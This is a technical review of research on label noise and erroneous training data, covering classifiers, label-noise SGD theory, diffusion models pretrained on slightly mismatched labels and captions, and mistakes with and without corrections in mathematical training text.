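Whether memorisation does harm depends on the labels and on the size of the network. Wen, Teng and Zhang (2022), in *Benign Overfitting in Classification*, studied a linear classifier whose parameters outnumber the training examples by a fixed ratio. With clean labels, fitting every example did no harm. They proved that with noisy labels, a classifier that fits every example keeps some minimum error however large the training set grows, while one stopped early does not. They found a similar pattern in residual networks trained on CIFAR-10 with randomly altered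 labels, where validation accuracy rose and then dropped sharply. At 20% noise, widening the network left its best accuracy unchanged but raised its final accuracy, so the extra width reduced the harm from memorisation but did not make the noise useful.

Suppressing memorisation directly also helps. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a regulariser designed to do this and applies it to a network trained on ImageNet with 10% wrong labels. With stronger regularisation, the network fitted fewer of the wrong labels but continued to fit the correct ones. Test accuracy was highest at a strength where this difference was especially clear.

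These experiments used artificial errors, but human errors seem to behave similarly. *Fisher Rank Inflation* (Bathula and Joshi, 2026) measured roughly how many independent directions the training examples push a network's last layer in. The number rose while networks memorised wrong labels and fell afterwards. With 60% wrong labels, it peaked at about 97, compared with 29 for clean labels. On a version of CIFAR-10 with real annotators' mistakes, 94% of the 100 examples that contributed most to the peak were wrongly labelled. This fits the idea that correct labels reinforce one another, while each wrong label needs its own adjustment.

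### Redrawing the errors at every step

*DisturbLabel* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2016) started from correct labels and, at each training step, replaced a random share α of the labels in the batch with labels drawn from all the classes, including the correct one. With ten classes, α = 20% makes 18% of labels wrong. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, a small network was more accurate with α at 10% or 20% than with no noise, and 50% gave lower accuracy than the smaller values. So when label noise was redrawn at each step, the best α was between zero and 50%.

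Disturbing the labels helped most when data was scarce. With 600 training digits, it cut the test error from 10.92% to 6.38%. With 6,000 digits the error fell from 2.83% to 1.89%, and with all 60,000 from 0.86% to 0.66%. The relative reduction shrank from 42% to 23%, as expected of a regulariser.

Other regularisers did about as well. On the full set of digits, dropout alone gave an error of 0.68%, and dropout with disturbed labels gave 0.63%. On CIFAR-10 without data augmentation, the error was 19.42% with dropout, 20.26% with disturbed labels and 22.50% with neither. Adding dropout lowered the best noise level. On MNIST, 20% noise became much worse than 10%, and on CIFAR-10 even 10% no longer helped the small network much. The tables give no spread across seeds, so the smallest gains, such as 7.08% to 6.98% for a larger network with dropout and augmentation, are weak evidence.

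### How label noise becomes a penalty

A model with two parameters, u and v, shows why redrawing matters. The model predicts the product uv, its only training target is 1, and its loss is ½(uv − 1)². The pairs (1, 1), (2, ½) and (4, ¼) all fit perfectly and lie in a curved valley of zero loss, which is sharper in some places than in others. A common measure of sharpness is the trace of the Hessian (the sum of the loss's second derivatives with respect to each parameter). Here it equals u² + v², which is 2 at (1, 1) and 4.25 at (2, ½).

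Now add a fresh error of +σ or −σ to the target at every step. If r is the gap between the prediction and the noisy target, a training step with step size η changes u to u − ηrv and v to v − ηru. A little algebra gives

(new u)² − (new v)² = (u² − v²) × (1 − η²r²)

Every step with a nonzero gap therefore brings u and v closer in size. Without noise, the gap falls to zero and the parameters stop wherever they first fit the target. The same happens with a fixed error, except that the parameters fit the wrong target. With resampled errors, the average of r² is at least σ², so the parameters keep moving along the valley towards its flattest point, where u = v. If η = 0.1 and σ = 0.5, the difference between the squares halves within about 280 steps. *The Map Behind the Flow* (2026) gives the rate of this drift in a two-factor model as a²σ²/(1 − a), where a corresponds to the step size. With large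 steps, the drift is therefore faster than the usual small-step formula, a²σ², predicts.

Networks with more parameters than they need also have valleys of solutions that fit the training data, and Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, showed that the same process operates there. Once the training loss is near zero, the ordinary gradient almost vanishes, but the label noise still moves the parameters at each step by

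(η/B) × the sum over the batch of (error in label i) × (gradient of the network's output on example i)

where B is the batch size. These pushes average to zero, and the slope of the loss pulls the parameters back towards the valley floor, so they jitter around it. For small step sizes, the variance of the jitter across the valley settles at about λ/2, where

λ = ησ²/B

In a direction with curvature h, moving a distance x from the valley floor raises the loss by ½hx², so the jitter adds λh/4 on average. The average loss is therefore higher in sharper parts of the valley, which creates a slight but persistent push towards flatter parts. Nothing opposes this push along the valley, so the movement accumulates.

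Damian and colleagues proved that training comes close to a stationary point (a place where the slope is zero) of

L(θ) + λR(θ)

For small steps, R(θ) is about a quarter of the trace of the Hessian. For larger steps, it penalises the largest curvatures more than proportionally. The proof assumes that the network is smooth, that training starts close to a perfect fit and that the step size is small enough for stability. The main result covers numerical targets, and an extension covers classification.

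The effect closely resembles that of noisy inputs, which act as a ridge penalty when fitting a straight line, but here the penalty also depends on the training settings. Doubling the noise σ quadruples λ, and quadrupling the batch size cancels the change. A noise level that works best with batches of 32 would therefore have to double with batches of 128 to give the same penalty. The drift is also slow. Li, Wang and Arora (2021) showed in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* that its speed is proportional to η², so it takes on the order of 1/η² steps to have a noticeable effect.

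The theorem describes where training goes, not whether a flatter solution classifies new cases better. Also, not every kind of label noise leads to flat solutions. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (2026) analyses a solvable model in which noise leads to the flattest solution if it is equally strong in all the outputs, but to sharper ones if it is uneven, as real labelling errors usually are.

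### Why Gaussian noise does less

*Shape Matters* (HaoChen, Lee and colleagues, 2020) explains why adding Gaussian noise to the parameters does not work as well as label errors. A label error moves the parameters in proportion to the gradient of the network's output, so the movements are larger where the output is more sensitive to the parameters. This biases training towards regions where the output is less sensitive. Gaussian noise lacks this bias because it has the same strength everywhere. In the two-parameter model, adding independent Gaussian noise to u and v does not change the expected value of u² − v².

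HaoChen and colleagues compared Gaussian noise with label noise on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes. They trained a network with large batches, which reduce the randomness of training and had lowered the network's accuracy. Gaussian noise of the best strength improved accuracy by about 2%, and label noise improved it by about 15%. But label noise only brought the network back to the accuracy of ordinary small-batch training, so a similar gain is unlikely when the batches are already small.

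The clearest theoretical benefit of label noise is in sparse regression, where only κ of d possible inputs affect the outcome. Li, Wang and Arora studied a linear model that builds its weights from squared parameters and starts from large values. Ordinary gradient descent needs a number of examples proportional to d, because the parameters change little relative to their starting values. With label noise, a number proportional to κ ln d is enough. For d = 10,000 and κ = 10, that is about 92 examples rather than 10,000, up to constant factors. HaoChen and colleagues had earlier proved a bound of order κ² for a similar model, up to logarithmic factors.

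Label noise does this because R becomes a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, which favours setting most of them to zero. Statisticians have long applied such a penalty directly, in a method called the lasso, and HaoChen and colleagues point out that the lasso recovers the weights from about as few examples as any method can. Ordinary gradient descent also favours solutions with mostly zero weights if it starts from small values. Label noise can therefore make up for poor starting values in this model, but there are simpler ways to do so.

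### Weak signals and linear networks

*How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization in the Low SNR Regime?* (Huang, Han et al., 2025) studies data whose useful signal is weak. In its data model, each example has two patches. One contains a fixed pattern whose sign gives the class, and the other contains random background that differs for every example. The number of dimensions is at least on the order of n², where n is the number of examples, and the pattern's strength relative to the background is at most on the order of 1/√n. The network has two layers, and only the first is trained.

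Under these conditions, ordinary gradient descent fits the training examples by memorising their backgrounds, and its test error stays at 0.24 or more. If training flips each label with a small probability at every step, the training loss never gets close to zero, but the test error becomes very small as the number of dimensions grows relative to n².

A few flipped labels barely change the average push towards learning the pattern, because all the examples share it. Each background appears in only one example, so flips of that example's label are not averaged out. Once the network has memorised an example confidently, a correct label adds only a small push, while a flipped one causes a large push back. Memorisation therefore stops growing, and the network's learning of the pattern catches up.

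The theorem requires a flip rate between a lower limit, which shrinks as the network and dataset grow, and an upper limit given by an unspecified constant. It shows that a range of rates works but does not identify the best one. In a simulation with 200 examples, 2,000 dimensions and a 10% flip rate, ordinary training fitted the data but tested poorly, while test accuracy with label flipping steadily improved. The number of dimensions was far below n², which is 40,000 for 200 examples, so the effect may well extend beyond the conditions of the proof. In a test on a subset of CIFAR-10, the advantage of flipping labels grew as Huang and colleagues added more noise to the images.

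*On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examines a network that is essentially a larger version of the product uv, in which a matrix of first-layer weights is multiplied by a row of second-layer weights. The first-layer weights start out much larger. Label noise makes the second layer oscillate, which gradually shrinks the first layer, just as it reduces u² − v² in the small model. The network then leaves the "lazy" regime, in which its weights stay close to their starting values, and the first-layer weights line up with the true solution.

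The analysis assumes a very wide network, tiny steps, Gaussian inputs and a small true solution that fits the data exactly. It also leaves out label noise in the second phase, so it explains how noise gets the network out of the lazy regime better than it explains what noise does afterwards.

Their experiment on CIFAR-10 used ResNet-18, a standard image network, and flip rates of 5%, 10% and 20%. All three rates improved test accuracy by around 1.5% over training without flips, so no rate was clearly best. The training used neither weight decay nor momentum, which practitioners normally use, so the gain over a well-tuned baseline could be smaller.

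### Label smoothing

Label smoothing changes the target without using any wrong labels. For an example labeled "dog", the target might be 91% for "dog" and 1% for each of nine other classes, instead of 100% for "dog". These are the average targets that result from redrawing 10% of labels at random from the ten classes. The usual loss for classifiers is linear in the target, so at any given parameter values the average loss over random redraws equals the loss with smoothed labels.

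Training can still turn out differently with smoothing than with flipping. Huang and colleagues note that the two are equivalent only on average, because flipping adds randomness to each step. Xie and colleagues compared them on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and found that smoothed labels gave nearly the same accuracy as ordinary training, while redrawn labels clearly improved it. The penalty λR may explain the difference, since it comes from the variance of the label errors, which smoothing removes. Smoothing still has the benefit of discouraging extreme confidence, because the loss is lowest when the network gives "dog" a probability of 91%.

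Xie and colleagues used one small type of network in their comparison, so it is weak evidence against smoothing in general. Zhang and colleagues list smoothing alongside label noise as a technique that can improve accuracy on new data. Both methods start from correct labels, so a developer who wants this kind of regularisation has no reason to leave errors in the dataset.

### A benefit reported without a noise-free run

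Hpone Myint, Wu and colleagues (2025) report in *Towards Scalable Meta-Learning of near-optimal Interpretable Models via Synthetic Model Generations* that a moderate level of label noise "enhances the model's learning process". Their model, MetaTree, turns a table of labelled data into a decision tree, a flowchart of simple questions that ends in a classification. They trained it on synthetic tables with 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% or 50% label noise. Accuracy peaked at about 0.68 for the three lowest rates and 0.66 for 40%, and stayed around 0.56 for 50%.

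The experiment had no run at 0% noise, so it can't show that some noise is better than none. The comparison also left out 5% label noise, the level used in the standard version of the method. The steep drop at 50% may occur because the data filters favour tables with few classes, and flipping half the labels in a two-class table removes all the information.

The noise is also unusual because it is in effect input noise. The labels are part of the table that MetaTree receives, while the tree it learns to produce stays correct. Any benefit could therefore come from matching the noise in the real tables used for testing, as it does for image classifiers that will be used on noisy pictures. The reported accuracies would fit an inverted U, but they would fit a curve that is flat from 0% to 30% and then falls equally well. Runs at 0% and 5% noise, each with several seeds, could distinguish the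 two.

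## Mismatched labels and captions in image pretraining

An image classifier takes a photograph and produces a label such as "macaw", while an image generator takes the label and produces a picture. A wrong label is therefore an error in the generator's input, but the picture it learns to produce is still a real one. Chen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Slight Corruption in Pre-training Data Makes Better Diffusion Models*, reported that generators trained with a few per cent of wrong labels or captions made better and more varied pictures than those trained with none. The errors stayed the same throughout training, which makes the result more surprising than a gain from label noise that is resampled as training proceeds.

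### How a label guides a diffusion model

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. Each training step takes an image x and mixes it with Gaussian noise ε:

z = √a · x + √(1 − a) · ε

The number a ranges from near one (a slightly noisy image) to near zero (almost pure noise). The network learns to predict ε from z, and the loss is the squared error of that prediction. To generate a picture, a program starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise over many steps.

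In a conditional diffusion model, the network also receives a condition, such as a class label or a caption, in the form of a list of numbers known as an embedding. Classifier-free guidance strengthens the condition's influence. The network learns to predict the noise both with the condition and with an empty one, and the program combines the two predictions during generation:

guided prediction = unconditional + s × (conditional − unconditional)

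The guidance scale s is usually above one. At s = 3, the label makes three times as much difference to each prediction as it would at s = 1. Higher scales tend to give more typical, recognisable pictures with less variety.

Guidance matters here because it can hide the effect of wrong labels. If a share η of the labels is wrong and the errors follow the class frequencies, the images labelled "macaw" have approximately this distribution:

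(1 − η) × (macaws) + η × (all images)

With η = 2.5%, a network that learned this perfectly would generate something other than a macaw for about one in forty macaw requests. Guidance pushes the output away from the distribution of all images, so it should suppress most of these mistakes.

### Seven levels of mismatch

Chen and colleagues trained more than 50 models. The main ones were latent diffusion models, which work on compressed images, trained either on ImageNet with its class labels or on CC3M, a collection of captioned web images. They corrupted 0, 2.5, 5, 7.5, 10, 15 or 20% of the data by changing randomly chosen ImageNet labels to other classes and swapping captions between pairs of CC3M images, so corrupted examples replaced clean ones. The ImageNet training settings imply about 70 passes over the data, so each wrong label appeared about 70 times during training.

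They also tested two other kinds of generator and two more realistic kinds of error. In one, labels changed only within a limited set of classes. In the other, GPT-4 rewrote captions so they no longer fitted the image properly.

No single number captures the quality of generated images, so they used several.

| Measure | What it captures | Better |
|---|---|---|
| Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) | Distance between real and generated images, in the features of an image classifier | Lower |
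| Inception Score | Whether a classifier confidently recognises each image, and whether the images cover many classes | Higher |
| CLIP score | Similarity between an image and its caption, according to a network trained to match them | Higher |
| Precision | Share of generated images that fall in the region of feature space that real images occupy | Higher |
| Recall | Share of real images that fall in the region that generated images occupy | Higher |
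| Entropy | How widely the generated images vary, in terms of the elements of the compressed image code | Higher, if variety is the aim |

FID fits a Gaussian distribution to the features of each set of images. If the means are m₁ and m₂ and the covariances C₁ and C₂, it equals

|m₁ − m₂|² + Tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½)

Chen and colleagues found that almost every measure improved with slight corruption, which they defined as 7.5% or less, and worsened as they added more. At the higher levels, Inception Score and entropy were sometimes still better than with clean data. The share of generated images that nearly copied a training image fell with corruption. Averaged over four types of model, FID was 14.91 with clean data, 14.23 with slight corruption and 16.98 with severe corruption. The average Inception Scores were 96.6, 98.1 and 65.0, respectively.

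The paper plots the results for the seven levels but doesn't tabulate them. Its exact figures compare 0% with 2.5% at various points in training on ImageNet, with a guidance scale of 2.5.

| Training steps | FID, 0% wrong | FID, 2.5% wrong | Inception Score, 0% wrong | Inception Score, 2.5% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 71.48 | 77.94 | 4.9 | 13.7 |
| 25,000 | 52.02 | 51.59 | 23.5 | 24.4 |
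| 50,000 | 20.88 | 21.16 | 71.3 | 64.3 |
| 75,000 | 14.49 | 13.08 | 93.9 | 97.1 |
| 100,000 | 12.66 | 12.24 | 103.3 | 109.4 |
| 125,000 | 10.44 | 9.25 | 164.4 | 167.2 |
| 150,000 | 10.12 | 8.98 | 170.2 | 175.8 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that slight corruption starts to help very early in training. But in the table, neither model is consistently ahead until 75,000 steps, which suggests a later start. By 150,000 steps, the wrong labels had lowered FID by 11%. Both models were still improving then, so the gap might change with longer training.

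Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned the models to follow outline drawings and segmentation maps (images that mark which region belongs to which object), and the models pretrained on slightly corrupted data again had the best FID and Inception Scores.

### Seeds and guidance scales

Chen and colleagues say they reported no error bars mainly because the experiments needed so much computation. Training one latent diffusion model took 2.5 days on eight high-end processors for ImageNet and 7.5 days for CC3M.

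A later study, *The FID Lottery* (Kyutai, 2026), gives some idea of how much chance could matter. It trained several hundred diffusion-type networks on ImageNet at the same image size. Training again with a new seed moved FID 3.2 times as much as drawing new samples from the same network. The standard deviation of FID was 1–2% of its average, and larger models or longer training hardly reduced it.

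If results in the slight-corruption study had a standard deviation of 2% between runs, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 2.8%. The 11% gap at 150,000 steps is about four times that, so it is probably real. But gaps of a few per cent between neighbouring corruption levels could easily be due to chance, and picking the best of seven levels makes a false peak more likely. The evidence that a few per cent of wrong labels helped these models is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular best percentage.

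The guidance scale also affects the comparison. With clean labels, the ImageNet model had an Inception Score of 138.5 at a scale of 2.0. At 2.5, it had already reached 170.2 before the end of training. Training on fixed wrong labels raised the score at 2.0 only to 140.3, so a small change in scale had a much larger effect than the corruption. Wrong labels also shrink the difference between the conditional and unconditional predictions, so the same scale may produce weaker guidance in a corrupted model. A difference between models at one scale could then reflect a change in effective guidance rather than in quality.

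Chen and colleagues dealt with much of this by generating images at many guidance scales from 1.5 to 10 and plotting FID against Inception Score. Slight corruption gave a better trade-off. Experiments still need several seeds even when the scale is tuned for each network. Kyutai found that this tuning halved the spread in FID across seeds but changed which seeds did best.

### The Gaussian-mixture argument

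To explain the benefit, Chen and colleagues analysed a simple model in which each class is a Gaussian distribution in d dimensions, with mean μ and variance one in every direction. The network is linear within each class, generation uses no guidance, and denoising runs for a long time. Training adds fresh Gaussian noise of strength γ to the embedding of the correct label, rather than using wrong labels.

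Suppose that a class has n training images with sample mean m and sample covariance S. The generated images then follow a Gaussian distribution with

mean = m / (1 + γ²)

covariance = S + |m|² γ²/(1 + γ²) × I

where I is the identity matrix. With γ = 0, the generator reproduces the mean and covariance of its training sample exactly, accidents included. Noise pulls the mean towards zero and widens the distribution in every direction. The entropy of the output rises by an amount proportional to γ²d, provided that the sample covariance has full rank (the sample varies in every direction).

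A wider distribution need not be a better one, so Chen and colleagues also calculated the distance to the true distribution. They used the squared 2-Wasserstein distance, which for Gaussians has the same formula as FID but applies to the data themselves. The contribution of the mean is

(d/n + γ⁴|μ|²) / (1 + γ²)²

This error has the same form as that of the straight line with noisy inputs, with d in place of σ² and |μ|² in place of β². A little noise therefore reduces it for any finite n. Widening the distribution also helps, because a finite sample is on average slightly less spread out than its source distribution. Chen and colleagues proved that if γ is at most of order 1/√n and |μ|² stays constant, the squared distance falls by at least order γ²d/n.

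The theorem supports the direction of the effect more than its size. ImageNet has nearly 1,300 images per class, so 1/√n is about 0.03. At γ = 0.03, noise reduces the error in the mean by less than 0.2%, while FID fell by 11%. The change in spread could matter more, especially when a class has fewer images than dimensions, so the sample doesn't vary at all in some directions.

The noise in the theorem also differs from that in the main experiments, where some labels are permanently wrong. Wrong labels put pictures of other things into a class, which should likewise pull the class's mean towards the overall average and widen its spread. But the spread widens in the directions that separate the classes, and the pull doesn't weaken as the dataset grows. The theorem applies more directly to a method that Chen and colleagues developed from it.

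### Noise without wrong labels

The paper's method, condition embedding perturbation, keeps every label correct and adds a small amount of uniform or Gaussian noise to its embedding at each training step. The table gives results for the latent diffusion model on ImageNet, including comparisons with other regularisers.

| Training | FID | Inception Score |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels only | 9.44 | 138.5 |
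| Dropout | 8.67 | 145.8 |
| Label smoothing | 8.49 | 146.3 |
| Wrong labels, fixed | 8.44 | 140.3 |
| Wrong labels, resampled | 8.13 | 143.1 |
| Embedding noise, fixed | 7.94 | 154.5 |
| Embedding noise, fresh, uniform | 7.00 | 170.7 |
| Embedding noise, fresh, Gaussian | 6.91 | 180.8 |

Label smoothing gave almost the same FID as fixed wrong labels and a higher Inception Score. Fresh embedding noise lowered FID about two and a half times as much as fixed wrong labels did. For both wrong labels and embedding noise, the fresh version beat the fixed one. These results fit the idea that the wrong labels acted as a crude regulariser and that the model learned nothing useful from the errors themselves.

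Adding noise to the embeddings improved the other generators. With uniform noise, FID fell from 6.76 to 5.51 for a diffusion transformer on ImageNet, from 19.85 to 17.93 for the latent diffusion model on CC3M, and from 23.59 to 22.91 for a faster generator distilled from Stable Diffusion. The last gain is only 3%, which a change of seed could produce.

As in classification, a developer with correct labels has no reason to corrupt them. It is less clear whether a developer whose labels are already slightly wrong should correct them. Chen and colleagues found that embedding noise also helped when ImageNet labels were corrupted, so the two kinds of noise can be combined, but the wrong labels may not help once embedding noise is present. If they don't, it would be best to correct the labels and then add embedding noise, though the gain might not justify the effort of correcting them.

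### Good pictures of the wrong thing

FID compares two collections of images without checking which label produced which image. A generator that drew excellent cats when asked for dogs, and excellent dogs when asked for cats, could have a perfect FID. Inception Score and precision have the same weakness. The CLIP score does measure how well an image matches its caption, and Chen and colleagues found that slight corruption improved this score.

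Peng and Jin (2026), in *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data*, found much less tolerance for wrong labels when they used a separate classifier to check whether each generated image belonged to the requested class. They trained diffusion models on CIFAR-10 with various shares of wrong labels and extended training to keep the amount of correct supervision constant. The last column below gives the calculated score for a generator that reproduced the labelling errors exactly and otherwise performed like the one trained on correct labels.

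| Wrong labels | Images that match the label | Expected from copying the errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94.1% | – |
| 9.1% | 84.2% | 85.6% |
| 23.1% | 69.9% | 72.5% |
| 33.3% | 57.9% | 62.9% |
| 50% | 40.6% | 47.4% |

FID stayed fairly stable throughout. Most of the fall in agreement is what one would expect from a generator that faithfully learned its training data, including the wrong labels, but the actual scores are somewhat lower. On CIFAR-100, agreement fell from 65.2% to 54.3% with 9.1% wrong labels.

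These results don't directly contradict the benefit from slight corruption, because the lowest nonzero level was above 7.5%. Guidance may also explain part of the difference, since it suppresses pictures from the wrong class. But the results show that a stable or improving FID doesn't prove that wrong labels are harmless. For example, a shop that generates product pictures from a catalogue would care far more about getting the right product than about a slightly better FID.

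Other recent work tries to correct for wrong conditions. *Robust Learning of Diffusion Models with Extremely Noisy Conditions* (2025) replaces the given labels with estimates that improve during training. It relies on the fact that networks tend to group similar images before they memorise errors. *Guiding Noisy Label Conditional Diffusion Models with Score-based Discriminator Correction* (2025) adds a small network that steers a trained generator away from the effects of wrong labels, without retraining the generator. Both methods are for people who already have a label problem, so they are not evidence against a small benefit at 2.5%.

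### Training on degraded images

Training images can be faulty as well as their labels. An image generator trained on blurred photographs in the ordinary way learns to produce blurred images, so developers usually discard such photographs. *Ambient Diffusion Omni* (2025) describes a way to use them that depends on how diffusion training works.

Adding Gaussian noise to a sharp photograph and a blurred one makes them more alike, because the noise hides the fine detail that only the sharp one has. With enough noise the two are practically indistinguishable, and the blurred one is almost as good for learning the rough layout of a scene, which is what the network has to recover from a very noisy image. The method trains a classifier to tell good images from bad ones at each noise level and finds the lowest level at which the two are nearly indistinguishable. It uses the bad images only above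 that level and the good images at every level.

*Ambient Diffusion Omni* reports successful training with images damaged by blur, motion blur and JPEG compression, as well as state-of-the-art FID on ImageNet. The damaged images were added to good ones, so the results support keeping bad images for part of the training but give no reason to degrade good ones. The best corruption fraction also varies with the diffusion noise level, so it can't be given as a single figure for the whole dataset.

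The benefit of the bad images came from the information left in them, and it grew when the damage was repaired. In *Ambient Dataloops* (2026), a model trained in this way restores the degraded images, and a new model trains on the restored versions. On CIFAR-10, the second model had a lower loss than the first at every noise level, for all four types of damage tested. Restoration lowered the datasets' FIDs relative to the clean images from between roughly 10 and 60 to below 5 in every case.

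### Label noise in classifier pretraining

Developers also pretrain classifiers by training a network on a large labelled dataset, then fitting a new classifier to its learned features for another task. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Label Noise in Pre-training on Downstream Tasks*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied how errors in the large dataset affect later tasks. They pretrained networks on ImageNet after deliberately changing some labels to wrong ones, and on YFCC15M, a collection of captioned images, after deliberately mismatching some images and captions.

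Slight noise in pretraining could improve accuracy when the new task's training and test images came from the same distribution, but noise always lowered accuracy when the test images came from a different one. A longer follow-up, *Impact of Noisy Supervision in Foundation Model Learning* (2024), reports a helpful range of up to 5% or 10% noise. With 5% noise, accuracy on test images from the same distribution improved under linear probing, which keeps the pretrained network unchanged and trains only a linear classifier on its features. Noise reduced robustness to images from a different distribution under both linear probing and LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small number of added parameters. The experiments covered ResNet-50 and a vision transformer.

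Chen and colleagues attribute both effects to changes in the network's features. Fitting a few wrong labels may force the network to keep details it could otherwise ignore. A new classifier can use some of these details when the test images resemble its training images, but they may mislead it when the camera, setting or style changes. The same change in the features would then help on one test and hurt on the other.

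A developer who measured accuracy only on images similar to the training data might choose 5% noise and release a network that performs worse on unfamiliar images. Users often apply pretrained networks to images the developer never anticipated, so clean labels are the safer choice.

Even a gain on matching images could come from extra training. Peng and Jin trained a vision transformer on ImageNet from scratch, and its accuracy was 73.8% with correct labels, 73.5% with 9.1% wrong labels and 74.8% with 50% wrong labels. They attribute the improvement at 50% to that model having twice as much training. On a subset with 100 classes, 50% wrong labels lowered accuracy from 64.5% to 45.9% despite the additional training.

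## Errors in mathematical training data

A worked solution in mathematical training data may include a mistake that the writer corrects at once, or one that nobody corrects. In reinforcement learning, where a checker rewards a model for answers that match an answer key, the key may be wrong. Corrected mistakes have clearly improved models in controlled experiments, while uncorrected mistakes and wrong answer keys have mostly made them worse.

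### Mistakes followed by corrections

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, studied corrected mistakes using iGSM, a collection of program-generated, school-style word problems. Each problem involves quantities that depend on one another, such as the number of backpacks in each film studio of a school. A solution computes one quantity per sentence, and a quantity is ready to compute only when the solution already contains everything it depends on. The arithmetic is kept easy by using only remainders after division by 23, so failures come from faulty reasoning rather than hard sums. The most common mistake is starting on a quantity before it is ready.

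Ye and colleagues inserted this kind of mistake on purpose. Before each sentence of a correct solution, with a probability called the retry rate, their program adds the start of a sentence about a quantity that is not ready, followed by the special token [BACK]. It may then add another mistake with the same probability, and so on. Suppose that Ann has 4 apples, Ben has 3 more than Ann, and Cara has twice as many as Ben. A solution with one inserted mistake would read:

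Define Ann's apples as a; so a = 4. Define Cara's apples as [BACK]. Define Ben's apples as b; so b = a + 3 = 7. Define Cara's apples as c; so c = 2b = 14.

At a retry rate of p, the expected number of mistakes before each correct step is p/(1 − p), so p is roughly the share of attempted steps that are wrong, or about half when p is 0.5.

They pretrained a model from scratch at each retry rate, always on the same number of tokens. Solutions with mistakes are longer, so a model trained at a higher rate saw fewer problems. Many test problems needed more steps than any in training. The table gives average accuracy for real mistakes and for a substitute that is easier to produce, explained below.

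| Retry rate | Real mistakes | Cheap substitute |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.8% | 91.8% |
| 0.05 | 93.3% | 94.1% |
| 0.1 | 94.9% | 95.5% |
| 0.2 | 96.2% | 95.1% |
| 0.4 | 96.4% | – |
| 0.5 | 97.5% | 74.6% |

With real mistakes, accuracy was still rising at the highest rate tested, so the experiment did not find the optimum. There must be one, since at a rate close to 1 the text would contain almost no solutions. The averages understate the benefit because they include easy tests on which every model scored nearly 100%. On one set of hard problems, accuracy rose from 78% with no mistakes to 94% at a rate of 0.5, even though the mistakes replaced clean text.

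A model trained on such text rarely makes more mistakes, for much the same reason that classifiers tolerate evenly spread wrong labels. Suppose that two quantities are ready and eight are not. Even at a retry rate of 0.5, each ready quantity comes next about 25% of the time and each unready one about 6%, so a model that writes the most likely continuation writes a correct step. Models trained at a rate of 0.2 used [BACK] fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average, while those trained at 0.5 used it two to four times on long problems.

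Ye and colleagues also tried leaving the mistaken words out of the loss, so that the model was not trained to write them. At a rate of 0.5, average accuracy hardly changed, going from 97.5% to 97.7%. The model therefore gains little from learning to write the mistakes, and the benefit comes from the text that follows them.

Detecting a mistake is much easier than recovering from one. Ye and colleagues took a model trained only on correct solutions and fitted a small detector to its internal activations. The detector was 99% accurate at identifying whether a quantity was ready to be computed. Making the model rewrite any sentence the detector flagged raised accuracy on one set of hard problems from 78% to only 80%. Pretraining on solutions that included mistakes followed by their corrections raised it to 95%.

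Light fine-tuning failed to teach a model to correct its mistakes. Ye and colleagues applied LoRA to the model trained on correct solutions, using text with a retry rate of 0.2. Average accuracy ended between 85.2% and 92.9%, depending on the settings, compared with 91.8% before fine-tuning and 96.2% for a model pretrained on the same kind of text. Fine-tuning all the parameters raised accuracy to 96.9%, but it took as many tokens as the original pretraining. Ye and colleagues suggest that a model must revise its internal computations after a mistake, which a small adjustment can't teach it to do.

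Real textbooks don't list tempting mistakes, so they also tried a substitute that requires no understanding of the problem. They picked a random later step from the same solution, inserted its opening words too early, and added [BACK]. Some of these steps could already be computed at that point, so [BACK] sometimes marked a valid step as a mistake.

Accuracy rose and then fell as the rate increased. The best rate tested was 0.1, but it beat 0.2 by only 0.4 points. At 0.5, accuracy was far below that of a model trained on no mistakes. At high rates, the false corrections probably teach the model to abandon valid steps, so the best fraction of mistakes depends on how reliable the corrections are. All these results come from one artificial family of problems, so there is no reason to expect the same percentages to suit ordinary mathematical text.

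### Flawed solutions without corrections

Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, fine-tuned language models on solutions with no corrections. Their main experiment used MATH, a collection of competition problems with human-written solutions, and tested the models on 500 problems. A larger model, Gemma 2 27B, also wrote solutions to the training problems, and they sorted these by whether the final answer was right. They then had it write thoroughly flawed solutions, with invented formulas and false lemmas, and substituted these for 25% to 100% of the solutions with right answers. The table shows results for a 2-billion-parameter model. The starting loss measures how unfamiliar the solutions were to the model before fine-tuning.

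| Solutions used for fine-tuning | Accuracy | Starting loss |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written, correct | 17% | 0.86 |
| Model-written, right final answer | 23% | 0.57 |
| Model-written, wrong final answer | 19% | 0.58 |
| 25% thoroughly flawed | 18% | 0.55 |
| 50% thoroughly flawed | 14% | 0.59 |
| 75% thoroughly flawed | 12% | 0.58 |
| 100% thoroughly flawed | 8% | 0.59 |

Replacing a quarter of the solutions with flawed ones lowered the score by 5 points, and larger shares lowered it further. A difference of 5 points is about the smallest that a test of 500 problems can reliably detect, but the steady fall across four levels is unlikely to be chance. When all the solutions were flawed, the model did worse than before fine-tuning, when it solved 12% of the problems without examples and 17% with four examples in the prompt. The lowest share tested was 25%, so a smaller share might still help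 slightly.

More surprisingly, training on correct human solutions worked no better than training on model-written solutions with wrong answers. The gap was larger on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, where accuracy was 29% after training on human solutions and 40% after training on model-written solutions with wrong answers.

Style is a likely reason. Fine-tuning lowers the loss on every token, including those that carry phrasing and layout rather than mathematics. The human solutions started with a much higher loss than any model-written set, even the fully flawed one, so a large part of the training on them probably taught the model to imitate an unfamiliar way of writing.

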